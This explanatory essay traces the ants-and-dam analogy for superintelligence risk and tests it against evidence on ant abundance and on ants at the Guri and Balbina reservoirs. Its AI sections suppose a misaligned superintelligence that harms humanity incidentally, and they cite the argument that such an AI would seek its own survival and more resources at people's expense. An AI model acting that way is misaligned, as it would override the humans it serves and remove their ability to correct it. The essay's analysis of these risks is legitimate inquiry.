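# The ants-and-dam analogy for AI risk, tested against evidence on ants and other insects

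## The analogy, who has used it and what it claims

The ants-and-dam analogy compares humanity, once a superintelligence exists, with ants whose nest lies where people want to build. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. The best-known version of the analogy comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answered questions from Reddit users in October 2015. One user taught AI to students who kept bringing up the evil robots of the *Terminator* films. The teacher thought the real danger was more mundane, that complex code nobody fully understands would optimize whatever function people wrote into it, regardless of the harm. The teacher asked whether this view was consistent with Hawking's own warnings.

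In a Reddit AMA, Stephen Hawking said that the media often misrepresent what people say about AI risk, and that "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." An AI that is extremely good at reaching its goals means trouble for people if its goals don't match theirs. You probably don't hate ants or step on them out of spite, he said, but if you run a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the area you are about to flood, "too bad for the ants". He ended by saying, "Let's not place humanity in the position of those ants." The full exchange is reposted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). Max Tegmark is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

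### Who said it first

Tegmark used the dam analogy before Hawking, who usually gets the credit for it. In 2015 the website Edge put its annual question to a couple of hundred scientists and writers, asking what they thought about machines that think. *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015) was one of the answers, and it listed eight bad arguments about AI. The sixth was that AI isn't intrinsically malevolent. Tegmark agreed that it isn't, but wrote that its goals could still conflict with yours. He compared this to how people treat ants. Most people have nothing against them, but when people decide to put a hydroelectric dam where ants have their nest, it is "too bad for the ants".

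Tegmark's dam analogy is about six months older than the question Hawking was answering. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, noted in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* that the contributors submitted their essays in January, and Boing Boing's *Very big thinkers ponder* (2015) linked to the collection on 21 January. Reddit began collecting questions for Hawking on 27 July, according to the archived notice, Hawking (2015), in *Science AMA Series*.

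Hawking quite possibly got the analogy from Tegmark. He sat on the scientific advisory board of Tegmark's institute, and "too bad for the ants" appears word for word in both texts. Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, a set of interview excerpts from the October 2015 issue, is even closer to Hawking's version. In it, Tegmark puts the listener in charge of a hydroelectric plant that will bring green energy to a large region, has them find an anthill in the flood zone, and assures them that they are not "an evil ant-killer". Hawking's answer also has the green energy, the person in charge and an "evil ant-hater". But Hawking wrote slowly, with a speech synthesizer, and UPI (2015) reported that his replies took weeks to compose, so he may have drafted his before or after Tegmark gave that interview. Tegmark's 2017 book, *Life 3.0*, also has a sentence almost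 identical to Hawking's. Either one borrowed from the other, or they worked from shared talking points. The dates show who published the dam analogy first, but not which of these explanations is right.

Ants appeared in the AI debate about two years before Tegmark's dam. *Omens* (Andersen, 2013), an Aeon magazine essay about the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues, describes a conversation with Daniel Dewey, a research fellow who specialized in machine superintelligence. Dewey worried that a powerful AI might use matter for large projects, such as building giant computers, and might take the Earth apart to make solar panels along the way. It might give human interests no thought, he said, "just like we don't take root systems or ant colonies into account" when putting up a building. The essay was out by 27 February 2013, when Centauri Dreams' *Bostrom* (2013) discussed it,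 and Andersen dates his visit to Oxford to the previous December.

H. G. Wells compared humans to ants in 1898, long before Dewey, with Martians as the superior intelligence. In *The Man on Putney Hill*, a chapter of *The War of the Worlds*, a soldier who has survived the invasion says it was never a war, "any more than there's war between man and ants." The ants build their cities and have their wars and revolutions until men want them out of the way, "and then they go out of the way." Unlike the superior intelligence in modern versions of the analogy, Wells's Martians feed on people ("We're eatable ants", the soldier adds), so they have a use for the humans as well as for the land.

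After 2015, versions of the analogy kept the ants but changed the construction project. In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris points out that people don't hate ants and sometimes take pains to avoid them, but that when ants seriously conflict with a goal, such as constructing a building like the one he was standing in, "we annihilate them without a qualm." On 7 October 2016, a year after Hawking's answer, *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) described the talk as recently released.

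Elon Musk's version of the analogy has a road instead of a dam. SmartCompany quoted him as saying, "We don't hate ants, we're just building a road, and so, goodbye anthill." The line probably comes from the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* Musk appeared in the film and was promoting it on Twitter in April 2018, when Ducharme (2018) wrote about it in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*. Musk used to say AI would treat people like house cats, as the journalist Kara Swisher reminded him in a New York Times podcast interview transcribed by Picciano in *Elon Musk Podcast*.

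In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, used a skyscraper instead of a dam when he discussed his new book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with the journalist Ezra Klein. When people build on top of an ant heap, he said, "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a skyscraper". Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes this line and attacks the interview. His main complaint is that Yudkowsky never explains how anyone would build a superintelligence. Newport compares this to lecturing on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus before anyone has cloned one. This is an objection to the premise, so you could accept it in full and still think the analogy correctly describes what would follow if a superintelligence existed.

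### Three claims in one image

The picture of the flooded anthill is so quick that it is easy to miss how much it asserts. It contains at least three separate claims:

1. Harm needs no malice. One agent can destroy another without any ill will, as a side effect of pursuing something else.

2. When a much stronger party wants a piece of ground and a weaker party is in the way, the weaker party is destroyed.

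3. Humanity as a whole could meet that fate.

The no-malice claim is about motive, the claim about being in the way is about what happens at one place, and only the third claim is about extinction. They need different evidence, and accepting the first two does not commit someone to the third.

The analogy was made to support the no-malice claim. Hawking was answering a question about *Terminator*, Tegmark was answering people who say that AI isn't malevolent, and Harris introduced his ants right after dismissing armies of malicious robots as a caricature. The ants illustrate this claim very well, because anyone who has laid a patio has probably killed some without hating them. Harm like this, done as a side effect and not as an aim, is usually called incidental harm.

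The versions differ in what the builder knows. Dewey's builder never thinks about the ants, while the one in Scientific American finds the anthill just before turning on the water and goes ahead anyway. Both are careless rather than malicious, but only the second could choose to spare the nest. That builder could move it or change the plans, if the nest mattered enough to them or if somebody else gave them a reason to.

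The claim about being in the way covers only cases of conflict, and Harris himself says that people step over ants on the sidewalk. Tegmark has given two explanations of why the stronger side wins. In the magazine interview, the builder prevails by being "more powerful than the ants". In a later video for the website Big Think, Tegmark says that the builder's goals win "because I'm smarter". He connects the two by arguing that intelligence is power, and that humans have more power than tigers, despite the tigers' muscles and claws, because humans are smarter. But concrete and water drown the anthill, so an argument from intelligence to outcomes has to account for the equipment.

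In the same video, Tegmark points out that babies live surrounded by people far smarter than they are, and that this usually works out fine because the parents' goals line up with the child's. So even on Tegmark's account, a gap in intelligence does no damage unless goals also clash, as they do in the dam analogy.

Hawking's analogy doesn't show that AI could cause human extinction. His answer describes one anthill in one flooded region. When the reservoir fills, those ants die, but ants of the same species over the next ridge carry on as before. The analogy extends to the end of humanity only if everyone on Earth lives in that one valley. Hawking goes from one colony to a whole species in his closing sentence, by putting "humanity" in the place of "those ants". The Independent did so more abruptly in the headline of *Stephen Hawking*, which said that AI "could wipe out humanity when it gets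 too clever". Hawking did believe that the stakes were about that high. In another answer he said that human-level AI was likely to be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity".

Defenders of the extinction claim who spell out their reasoning add a premise about scale. Before mentioning ants, Dewey described an AI that takes the planet apart for solar panels, which would leave no next ridge for survivors. Hawking added his premise in reply to a biologist who doubted that an AI would compete for resources the way an evolved species does. He accepted that a designed AI could in principle have any goals. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for the point that survival and more resources help with almost any goal, so a very intelligent AI would probably come to seek both, which could "cause problems for humans whose resources get taken away." Whether that argument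 is right doesn't depend on anything about insects.

People who use the analogy also differ in how strongly they hold the extinction claim. "It's a risk not a prediction," Musk told Swisher. Yudkowsky's title is much less tentative. Stronger claims need more evidence. One good historical example gives considerable support to the claim that a stronger party *could* wipe out a whole species by accident, but showing that this is what normally happens requires a pattern, and the species that survived count against it.

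Better examples for the extinction claim were available all along. In Andersen's essay, another Oxford researcher, Stuart Armstrong, compares humans with chimpanzees: a tiny difference in intelligence separates seven billion people from "a permanent place on the endangered species list." Tegmark's later TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, replaces the ants with the West African black rhino, which people drove extinct without being "evil rhinoceros haters". The rhino illustrates extinction in a way that an anthill under a reservoir does not. But although poachers had no grudge against rhinos, they killed them to get their horns, which makes the poachers closer to Wells's hungry Martians than to Hawking's engineer.

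Critics of the analogy reply that humans have been flooding, plowing and paving over anthills for a very long time, and ants are still everywhere. Wells's soldier saw this difficulty too. "If we were the size of ants we might pull through," he says a few minutes after his speech about men and ants, but human civilization is "all too bulky". The reply doesn't affect the first two claims, since nobody thinks the drowned colony survived. It challenges the third, which can be tested against real cases. Records show what a reservoir did to the ants on the land it covered, and what happened when a government tried to exterminate an ant species. At least one insect that once swarmed in enormous numbers is now extinct.

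### Which ants?

Much of the disagreement arises because "ants" means one thing in the warning and another in the reply. A few terms from biology help distinguish the two meanings.

A colony is one ant society, usually made up of one or more queens, the workers and the brood (eggs, larvae and pupae), living in one nest or a group of linked nests. The queen lays the eggs. The workers are females that dig, forage, feed the brood and defend the nest, and they mostly don't reproduce. *I like to think of myself as an ant colony*, from the Game & Wildlife Conservation Trust, a British charity, compares a colony to a single body. In this comparison, soldiers act as an immune system, and workers look for eggs that the queen didn't lay and destroy them, much as immune cells suppress a cancer. If the comparison is fair, flooding an anthill is more like killing one large animal than wiping out a town.

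A species is, roughly, a group of organisms that can breed with one another. A taxon is any named group of organisms, such as a single species or the entire ant family, Formicidae. Hawking's "those ants" are a colony, while the ants that are "still everywhere" are the family. Both statements can be true, and neither shows how any particular species is doing.

Abundance is the number of individuals, and biomass is their total mass, which for insects researchers often report as dry mass or as the mass of the carbon they contain. Abundance can rise while biomass falls, for example if a small ant species replaces a large one. Neither measures the number of species. In principle, a field overrun by a single ant species could match a forest with fifty in both the number and total weight of its ants.

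## How many ants there are and what the count leaves out

People who answer the analogy by pointing out that ants are still everywhere can cite a large count in support. Earth has about 20 quadrillion ants (2 followed by 16 zeros), or roughly 2.5 million for every person, according to *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022), a study by a team at the University of Hong Kong.

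If the reply means only that people haven't wiped out the ants, this count is enough to prove it, even if it is ten times too high. The count can't support the stronger claim that people haven't done ants much harm, because nobody made an earlier count to compare it with.

### From leaf litter to a world total

The team worked almost entirely from counts published by other researchers. The environmental news site Mongabay reports in *How many ants live on Earth* (2022) that they went through nearly 20,000 studies and kept 489. Many of the others gave no abundance figures or used nonstandard collecting methods. Of the 489 studies, 465 deal with ants on the ground and 24 with ants in trees.

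The ground studies used two methods, leaf-litter sampling and pitfall traps. In leaf-litter sampling, researchers collect the dead leaves and humus from a measured patch, usually a square meter, then extract and count the ants. A pitfall trap is a small container, often a plastic cup, sunk into the soil so that passing ants fall in. Researchers count the catch after a set time.

Schultheiss and colleagues had about twice as many pitfall entries as litter entries (1,564 against 791), but they used only the litter entries for the world total because a litter sample gives ants per square meter, which you can multiply by an area. A pitfall trap gives ants per trap per day, and the size of the area those ants came from is unknown. The catch also depends on how much the ants move around, so a few active ants on bare ground could fill a trap as quickly as a dense population that mostly stays put.

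The team multiplied the average density of ants in leaf litter in each biome (a broad type of environment, such as tropical moist forest or savanna) by the biome's worldwide area, then added up the results. This gave about 3 quadrillion ants on the ground, with a standard error of 0.7 quadrillion. Tropical moist forests and tropical savannas hold 61% of them, on about 38% of the land where ants live. The litter samples covered about 26,800 square meters in total, less than three hectares. They came from small patches scattered over much of the world, though very few were from Australia and Europe.

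The first of two additions to the count is for ants in trees, which researchers sample by blowing insecticide fog into the canopy and collecting what drops. There were only 24 such studies, mostly from tropical rainforests, and the team presented the result as a general indication of size rather than a reliable number.

The second addition is much bigger. Litter sampling and fogging catch mostly foragers, the workers that leave the nest to look for food, while most of a colony stays at home. Going by published figures, the team assumed that foragers make up 22% of an average colony, and scaled everything up to match. The main calculation doesn't list the tree ants separately, but working backward from the total, they must come to about 1.4 quadrillion:

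(3 quadrillion on the ground + 1.4 quadrillion in trees) × 100/22 ≈ 20 quadrillion

This means that more than three quarters of the ants in the total were never caught. The team added them by assuming that foragers make up 22% of a colony. If the share were 30%, the same samples would give about 14.5 quadrillion ants, and if it were 15%, about 29 quadrillion. The team considered 22% cautious because a colony's foragers are very unlikely to all be outside at once. But the published margin of error, plus or minus 5 quadrillion, reflects only how much the samples differed from one another, not any doubt about the 22%.

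To estimate the ants' total weight, the team averaged body weights for 534 species, which ranged from 0.004 to 57 milligrams, and got 1.24 milligrams of dry weight per worker. About half of that is carbon, so 20 quadrillion ants contain about 12 million metric tons of carbon, at 0.62 milligrams each. That's more than all wild birds and mammals combined, and about a fifth of the roughly 60 million metric tons in living people. Each person's share of 2.5 million ants would contain about 1.5 kilograms of carbon, compared with about 7.5 kilograms in an average person.

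### The guesses it replaced

Earlier estimates mostly started with the number of all insects and assumed that some percentage of them were ants. The number of all insects, a billion billion, came from a 1960 paper by C. B. Williams, who extrapolated from insect densities in southeastern England to all the land on Earth. Williams called this a "questionable occupation". He trusted the figure only to within a factor of 100, according to *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022), a commentary on the new count in the same journal.

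The biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson assumed that 1% of those insects were ants, which gives 10 quadrillion ants. Accounts of their later estimate differ. Schultheiss and colleagues report that the pair lowered it to between 1 and 10 quadrillion, whereas Fayle and Klimes say the pair estimated 100 quadrillion in 2009, assuming that ants were 10% of insects. The oldest published estimate that Fayle and Klimes could find, 1 quadrillion, appeared in a 1983 children's book of animal facts, which credited unnamed scientists and gave no calculation.

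If the new count is right, Hölldobler and Wilson's first guess was off by only a factor of two. In an interview carried by the Press Herald, Patrick Schultheiss attributed this to Wilson's "gut feeling" for ants. But the match should not count as confirmation, because the guess started from a number with a hundredfold uncertainty and landed close by chance.

The guesses about weight were less accurate. An estimate of about 70 megatons of carbon was the best support for the claim that all the ants on Earth weigh as much as all the people. It relied on just two ant studies, both from lowland rainforests on the Southeast Asian islands of Borneo and Seram. Those forests are particularly rich in ants.

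### A second estimate

A few months after the ant count, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel published *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (2023), which estimates the mass of all arthropods on land, including insects, spiders, mites and centipedes. They estimated that the arthropods in soil and leaf litter have a dry mass of about 200 megatons, give or take a factor of two, and that ants make up about 10% of it. Their separate estimate for ants is 25 megatons, with a range of 10 to 50.

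The Hong Kong team's 12.3 megatons of carbon corresponds to 24.6 megatons of dry mass, so the two estimates look almost identical. This is partly luck. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated 50 quadrillion ants (with a range of 10 to 90), two and a half times as many, and that's without the ones in trees. Their ants are also lighter, at 0.84 milligrams of dry weight each. More ants and lighter ants roughly cancel out. (Their own numbers don't quite multiply out either: 25 megatons shared among 50 quadrillion ants is only 0.5 milligrams each. They estimated number and mass separately, from sites that only partly overlap.)

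Rosenberg's team has the better method for estimating the average weight of an ant. The Hong Kong team averaged over a list of species, which counts a rare, large species as much as a tiny one that is abundant over a wide area. Rosenberg's team used whole communities in which researchers had both counted and weighed the ants, so common species count for more. At their average weight, the 20 quadrillion ants originally estimated would contain about 8 megatons of carbon instead of 12.

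Their results also contradict Wilson's claim, which the Hong Kong team quotes at the top of its paper, that ants make up two-thirds of the biomass of all insects. Insects are about two-thirds of the arthropod mass in the soil and ants are about a tenth, so ants are around 15% of soil insects by mass. Termites outweigh them there by about four to one.

These differences hardly matter for the ants-and-dam analogy, because there are a great many ants by either team's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues say the Hong Kong method gives 10 to 60 quadrillion ants, depending on the assumptions, which is well within their own range.

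### Why the count may be too low, or too high

Fayle and Klimes think the estimate is probably too low, partly because fogging a rainforest from the ground probably misses much of the canopy. One study in Borneo fogged every layer of the canopy and found 806 ants per square meter, compared with an average of 40 for ground-based fogging at the same location. Borneo has unusually many ants, so the figure of 806 can't be applied to all tropical forests. But geography can't explain a twentyfold difference at a single location, so ground-based fogging likely misses most of the ants in the canopy.

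The count may also be too low because it misses ants in the soil. Fayle and Klimes cite a worldwide survey of soil and litter animals that found about 1,000 ants per square meter in tropical forests, where Schultheiss and colleagues had 28 to 58. The comparison is probably a bit unfair, because digging up soil can bring up ants inside their nests, which Schultheiss and colleagues add in a later step. Dividing 28 and 58 by 22% to include them gives about 130 and 260 ants per square meter, so the soil survey's figure is still four to eight times higher. Schultheiss told Mongabay that underground ants alone could add another 2 to 20 quadrillion. The count also leaves out boreal forests, mangroves, queens, males and brood, and it had hardly any data from central Africa.

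The criticism from Fayle and Klimes that matters most for the analogy implies that the estimate of 20 quadrillion ants may be too high. People have modified about 55% of the world's ice-free land. If ant researchers prefer to work in places that people have left alone, which Fayle and Klimes think is likely, then the average densities come mainly from good habitat. The Hong Kong team multiplied those densities by the full area of each biome, without allowing for how much of it is now farmland or city. The total may therefore include ants in forests that have since been cut down, and a critic who uses it to show how well ants cope with human construction may be partly counting ants on land as it was before the construction.

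In the most extreme case, where every sample came from untouched land and modified land has no ants, only 45% of the total would be real, or about 9 quadrillion ants. This figure is rough because people haven't cleared every biome equally. The actual overcount must be much smaller, since farms and parks do have ants and some of the samples came from plantations and cities. Rosenberg and colleagues treated cropland and pasture as separate categories with their own densities, and still estimated more ants than the Hong Kong team did. This bias therefore doesn't undermine the claim that ants are extremely numerous, but it makes the total poor evidence of how people have affected them.

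### Forests, plantations and city parks

Ant densities in different habitats are more informative about that. In the litter samples, forests had four times as many ants per square meter as shrubland. The forest category includes both native and planted forests, but Fayle and Klimes note that forested habitats generally had more ants than plantations, as earlier studies also found.

Pitfall traps cover more kinds of habitat, including ones with no leaf litter to collect. The catch was highest in savannas, followed by wetlands and shrubland, and lowest in urban green spaces, where it was a sixth of the savanna figure. Co-lead author Sabine Nooten said in the study's press release, the University of Hong Kong's *HKU initiates Global Ant Census* (2022), that ants "become less common in human-made habitats".

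The sixfold gap probably exaggerates a city's effect on ants. Pitfall traps partly measure how active ants are, and ants may move around more in open, dry country like savanna. Traps in tropical forests and grasslands also catch two to three times as many ants as traps in their temperate counterparts, and most of the pitfall data come from temperate regions. Comparing a tropical savanna with a park in a cooler country therefore mixes the effect of the city with that of the climate. A fairer test would compare a park with the uncleared land next to it, or better, with the same land before anybody built there.

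However, urban green spaces are unpaved. Ants under buildings or parking lots presumably do worse, and the traps didn't sample them.

In the habitat data, ants seem to be fewer, in some cases much fewer, in places that people have taken over, but still present. This doesn't fit either side's slogan very well. The builder in Hawking's analogy leaves nothing alive on the site, while a plantation or a park leaves a smaller population, probably with a different mix of species.

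### Why one count can't show a trend

Measuring a trend takes at least two comparable counts from different periods, but the ant estimate pools data from different decades into one number. The studies in the team's initial database go back about 80 years, according to Mongabay, and the literature search stopped in February 2020. If ant numbers had fallen by a third since 1970, the pooled estimate would lie between the earlier and later values and wouldn't show the decline. Rosenberg and colleagues also combined several decades of measurements.

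When a reporter asked whether ant numbers were falling, Schultheiss answered, "To be honest, we have no idea." The Press Herald ran the story in September 2022, and Smithsonian magazine's *An Estimated 20 Quadrillion Ants Live on Earth* credits the interview to Dino Grandoni of The Washington Post. Nooten said in the Press Herald story that the team had not yet tried to measure change over time and that this would come next. Schultheiss was a little more hopeful in a CNN report on the website of the television station KVIA. He thought the existing data might already show some change, and mentioned farming and logging as possible influences.

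Repeating the global estimate would be of little use for detecting a decline, because its margin of error is about 25% of the total. If another team repeated it in 2040 with fresh samples and the same percentage error, ant numbers would have to fall by roughly half before researchers could be confident that the difference between the two totals wasn't noise. Smaller declines could still be very serious, but they would go unnoticed. To detect them, researchers have to sample the same places with the same methods year after year.

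A few teams have tracked ant populations over time. *Abundance, occurrence and time series* (2023) covers monitoring in a rainforest in Panama from 2009 to 2021. Worker ants in the leaf litter showed signs of decline, while the winged forms of army ants in the same forest stayed relatively stable.

Utta and colleagues (2025) report on a reserve in central Amazonia where researchers set 300 pitfall traps in each of 2006, 2012, 2014 and 2018. Both the number of ants and the number of species dropped sharply in 2014, then recovered by 2018. The results would have looked like a collapse if the study had ended in 2014, or a boom if it had started then.

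The longest record is from Denmark, where Sheard, Rahbek and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term trends in the occupancy of ants*, used museum specimens and volunteers' records to follow 29 species over 119 years. They tracked occupancy, roughly the share of sites where a species occurs. Five species became more widespread, four became less so, six fluctuated, and 14 showed no detectable change. A species can become much less abundant at every site without disappearing from any, so occupancy is a poor measure of how many individual ants Denmark has lost or gained.

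There still doesn't seem to be an estimate of the global trend for ants. *The global distribution of known and undiscovered ant biodiversity* (Kass, Guénard and colleagues, 2022) lists whether insect biomass is in major decline worldwide among the basic questions that remain open.

Even a perfect record of total ant numbers could miss changes like those in Fiji. *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna* (2025) reports that 79% of the ant species found only in Fiji are in decline, while recent arrivals are expanding.

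Small ranges are common among ants. Kass and colleagues mapped 14,328 ant species and subspecies, but 5,168 of them had so few records that the team could only draw a zone around the known locations. Some of these ants are probably more widespread than the records suggest, because nobody has searched for them thoroughly. Others may live in only one small area, which makes them more likely to go extinct. A species with a million workers in a single valley would make up one part in 20 billion of the world's ants, so its extinction wouldn't show up in the global count.

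## What a hydroelectric dam did to ants in Venezuela

Lago Guri, a reservoir in the Venezuelan state of Bolívar, is a real counterpart to Hawking's hydroelectric project. It covers 4,300 square kilometers (Rao, Terborgh and Nunez 2001, *Increased herbivory in forest isolates*). Ecologists there could compare ants on land that the dam had changed with ants on the nearby mainland.

The water didn't cover everything. A reservoir fills the valleys first, and any hill that rises above the final water level becomes an island. Guri has hundreds of these islands, according to the ecologist John Terborgh, who studied them with students and colleagues for 14 years. The smallest was barely as big as a tennis court and the largest covered hundreds of hectares, as Terborgh (2015) writes in *Why We Simply Must Have Predators*. (A hectare is a square with sides of 100 meters.)

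Nobody seems to have counted the ant nests in the valleys before the flood, so the number killed is unknown. Some ants can escape rising water. *Spatiotemporal patterns of species turnover in ground-dwelling ant assemblages* (Lopes, 2019), a master's thesis about a Brazilian dam, explains that invertebrates in naturally flooded Amazon forests either move along the shore or climb tree trunks, but may not manage this in the short time a reservoir takes to fill. A reservoir also doesn't drain after a few months, so ants that climb trees can't return to the ground. Almost every colony below the waterline probably died, as in Hawking's version.

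### More leaf-cutter colonies on smaller islands

At Guri, researchers studied leaf-cutter ants of the genus *Atta*. Worker ants cut up leaves and carry the pieces to an underground nest, where the colony uses them to grow a fungus for food.

*Variation in leaf-cutter ant (Atta sp.) densities in forest isolates* (Rao, 2000) reports 5.6 mature colonies per hectare on small islands, 2.3 on medium ones and 0.72 on large ones. Rao found none in 5.5 hectares on the mainland.

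The mainland may still have had leaf-cutters, because 5.5 hectares is a small area to search. If colonies had been as dense there as on the large islands, you would expect about four in the area searched, and the chance of finding none would be about 2%, assuming colonies are scattered at random. So the mainland probably had fewer colonies per hectare than even the large islands. But if it had one colony per 18 hectares, for example, a search of that size would usually find none.

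A year later Terborgh and colleagues published *Ecological meltdown in predator-free forest fragments* (2001), which covers islands of 0.25 to 0.9 hectares. Leaf-cutter ants, rodents, howler monkeys and iguanas were 10 to 100 times as dense there as on the nearby mainland. That range covers all four groups, so the figure for ants alone could be anywhere within it.

### Why the colonies multiplied

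The Guri researchers attribute the ants' abundance to release from predators. When the animals that eat a species disappear, more of its young survive, and the population grows until something else limits it, such as a shortage of food. Large predators need a lot of space, and Terborgh found none on islands smaller than about 10 hectares.

This explanation fits howler monkeys well but needs adjusting for ants, since jaguars and eagles don't hunt them. The small islands also had plenty of animals that eat insects, including birds, lizards, frogs and spiders. Lopez and Terborgh (2007), in *Seed predation and seedling herbivory as factors in tree recruitment failure*, report that predators of invertebrates were much denser on these islands than on the mainland. "Predator-free" in the title of the 2001 paper means free of animals that hunt vertebrates. If the leaf-cutters were released from predators,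 the islands must have lacked some particular enemy of theirs.

Rao mainly suspected armadillos, which dig up ant nests. Burrow counts suggested that there were more armadillos on the larger landmasses, but Rao did not count the animals themselves.

The best evidence comes from young colonies. A single queen starts a leaf-cutter colony by digging a hole, and Rao found more new colonies per hectare on the larger landmasses, the opposite of the pattern for mature ones. So queens were starting plenty of colonies there, but few matured. Rao then put wire-mesh cages over some new and young colonies to keep predators out, which improved survival at every site. Uncaged colonies survived significantly more often on small islands than on larger landmasses.

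Food is another possible explanation. Leaf-cutters often do well along roads and in young, regrowing forest, where fast-growing plants have the leaves they prefer. A small island is nearly all forest edge, so it might have plenty of food for them. Rao's experiment doesn't rule out food as a contributing cause. But a cage doesn't give a colony more food, so predators must have killed many of the young colonies that died without cages.

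A second reservoir, at the Balbina hydroelectric dam in the Brazilian Amazon, offers a partial test. In *Efeito do isolamento e perda de área de floresta*, a thesis dated 2009, Nogueira (2020) compared 25 islands of 2 to 3 hectares with 28 one-hectare strips of continuous forest. The islands had 2.5 times as many leaf-cutter nests per hectare as the forest. The nests were about the same size in both places and took up 14% of the ground on the islands and 6% in the forest.

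Nogueira expected fewer of the ants' enemies on the islands. But armadillos were about as common there as in the forest, and so were phorid flies, whose larvae develop inside ants. Only army ants, which raid other insects' nests in large groups, fit the prediction. Nogueira found three species in the forest and none on the islands.

The armadillo explanation seems to hold at Guri but not at Balbina. Army ants could be the missing enemy at Balbina, or food could matter more there than it did at Guri. Nogueira didn't run a cage experiment that could separate these possibilities, and warns against ruling out armadillos and flies entirely.

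### The ants and their food supply

The dense ant colonies on Guri's small islands were eating the young trees. Rao and Terborgh's group first tested which of 43 common tree species the ants preferred, then counted young trees on islands of different sizes. On medium and large landmasses, saplings of the preferred species were scarcer than expected. On small islands, saplings of the less preferred species were scarce too. This would fit ants running short of their favorite leaves and moving on to the rest, although the counts alone can't prove that ants were responsible.

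Lopez and Terborgh tested other explanations on islands that had existed for 16 years, where saplings of many species were dying faster than new ones replaced them. Rodents were unusually common on some of these islands and might have been eating the seeds, so the researchers put out seeds of 18 tree species, some exposed and some lightly buried. In general, seeds didn't disappear faster on the islands with many rodents.

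Lopez and Terborgh also left seedlings exposed to herbivores for four months. The most seedlings died on small islands with many rodents and leaf-cutter ants. To separate the effects of the two, they used cages that let in either insects and other arthropods only, or arthropods and rodents. Seedlings survived equally well in both kinds of cage, so the rodents did no additional damage. They concluded that arthropods, and leaf-cutter ants in particular, were the main reason new trees weren't growing up.

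According to Terborgh, seedlings disappeared first, then small saplings, then larger saplings and woody vines, and after a decade or more the big canopy trees began to die. Howler monkeys and iguanas also contributed by stripping leaves in the canopy at the same time. By the end of the study, the forest on these islands was a tangle of shrubs and vines, and the herbivores had brought about "their own self-destruction".

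Terborgh's account of this last stage has no colony counts, so it isn't clear how far leaf-cutter numbers fell or whether any colonies survived. But the islands "barely sustained any life at all", so it's very unlikely that they still had anything like the 5.6 mature colonies per hectare that Rao counted during a boom.

### Did the islands make up for the flood?

Even at the height of the boom, small islands could have made up for the drowned colonies only if there were enough of them. Suppose the whole area originally had 0.72 mature colonies per hectare, as the large islands did in Rao's survey. The small islands had 5.6, so the share of the former land they would have to make up for colony numbers to break even is:

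0.72 / 5.6 ≈ 13%

If all 4,300 square kilometers were once land with ants, they had about 310,000 colonies. The small islands would need a total area of about 550 square kilometers to hold as many. Land that became large islands doesn't affect this comparison, because its colony density is the same before and after.

Guri has far less land on small islands than that. Terborgh puts the number of islands in the hundreds. Even a thousand islands of 10 hectares each would cover 100 square kilometers, a little over 2% of the reservoir's area. At 5.6 colonies per hectare, they would have 56,000 colonies, less than a fifth of the original number.

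This result depends on the original density of colonies. If it was only a hundredth of the density on the small islands, the extreme end of the range in *Ecological meltdown in predator-free forest fragments*, the small islands would need to make up just 1% of the land, or 43 square kilometers. A few hundred islands of 10 hectares could provide that, but the islands in that paper were all smaller than a hectare, and it would take almost 5,000 of those. A net loss of leaf-cutter colonies is therefore very likely but not certain, and any gain would have lasted only as long as the trees did.

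At Balbina, leaf-cutters were only 2.5 times as dense on small islands as in the forest, so small islands would have to make up 40% of the original land to hold as many leaf-cutters as it did before the flood. The lake has 3,546 islands. If every one were 3 hectares, the largest size that Nogueira studied, they would add up to about 106 square kilometers. *Effects of Dam-Induced Landscape Fragmentation on Amazonian Ant–Plant Mutualistic Networks* (Emer, Venticinque and Fonseca, 2013) says the dam flooded 3,129 square kilometers of forest, while *Life history induces markedly divergent insect responses to habitat loss* (2025) gives about 2,512. By either estimate, the islands would make up only 3 or 4% of the land. Many of the real islands are much larger, but Nogueira didn't measure whether leaf-cutters are unusually dense on those.

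Brazil tried to compensate for the flooding in 1990 by protecting about 9,400 square kilometers of forest next to the lake as the Uatumã Biological Reserve, around three times the area the reservoir flooded. The reserve may have saved many ant colonies from later clearing, but it didn't replace any of the drowned ones, because the forest was already there.

### Ants that lost on the islands too

Leaf-cutters can eat many kinds of plants, which helps them on a small island. Some other ants at Balbina are much more specialized. They nest only inside certain plants that grow hollow chambers for them, and in return they defend the plants against animals that eat them. Between December 2009 and July 2010, about 20 years after the dam began operating, Emer and colleagues searched for these plants and their ants on 20 islands, at five sites near the lake's edge and at six sites in undisturbed forest.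 Each site had one plot, 600 meters long and 5 meters wide.

The forest plots had 15 species of specialized plant-ants and the island plots had only seven, even though the team searched more than three times as many plots on islands, which should have helped them find rare species there. Both the colonies and their host plants were sparser on the islands. About 34% of the host plants on islands had no ants, compared with 18% in the forest.

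If a plant species dies out on an island, the ants that nest only in it die out too, and plants that lose their ants lose their defenders. On the islands, the team found eight other ant species living in some of the empty chambers. These ants normally nest elsewhere, such as on the ground or in hollow twigs, and they don't protect the plant. Checking only whether the plants had ants in them would therefore have missed part of the damage.

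Most vertebrates at Balbina also did badly. *Widespread Forest Vertebrate Extinctions Induced by a Mega Hydroelectric Dam* covers 35 species on 37 islands and counts each species on each island as one population. About 42% of these populations had disappeared, assuming every species had lived at all 37 sites before the dam. When the researchers used island size to extend the estimate to all 3,546 islands, the estimated loss rose to 70%, because most islands are small. Only the 25 islands larger than 475 hectares were likely to have kept at least 80% of the species.

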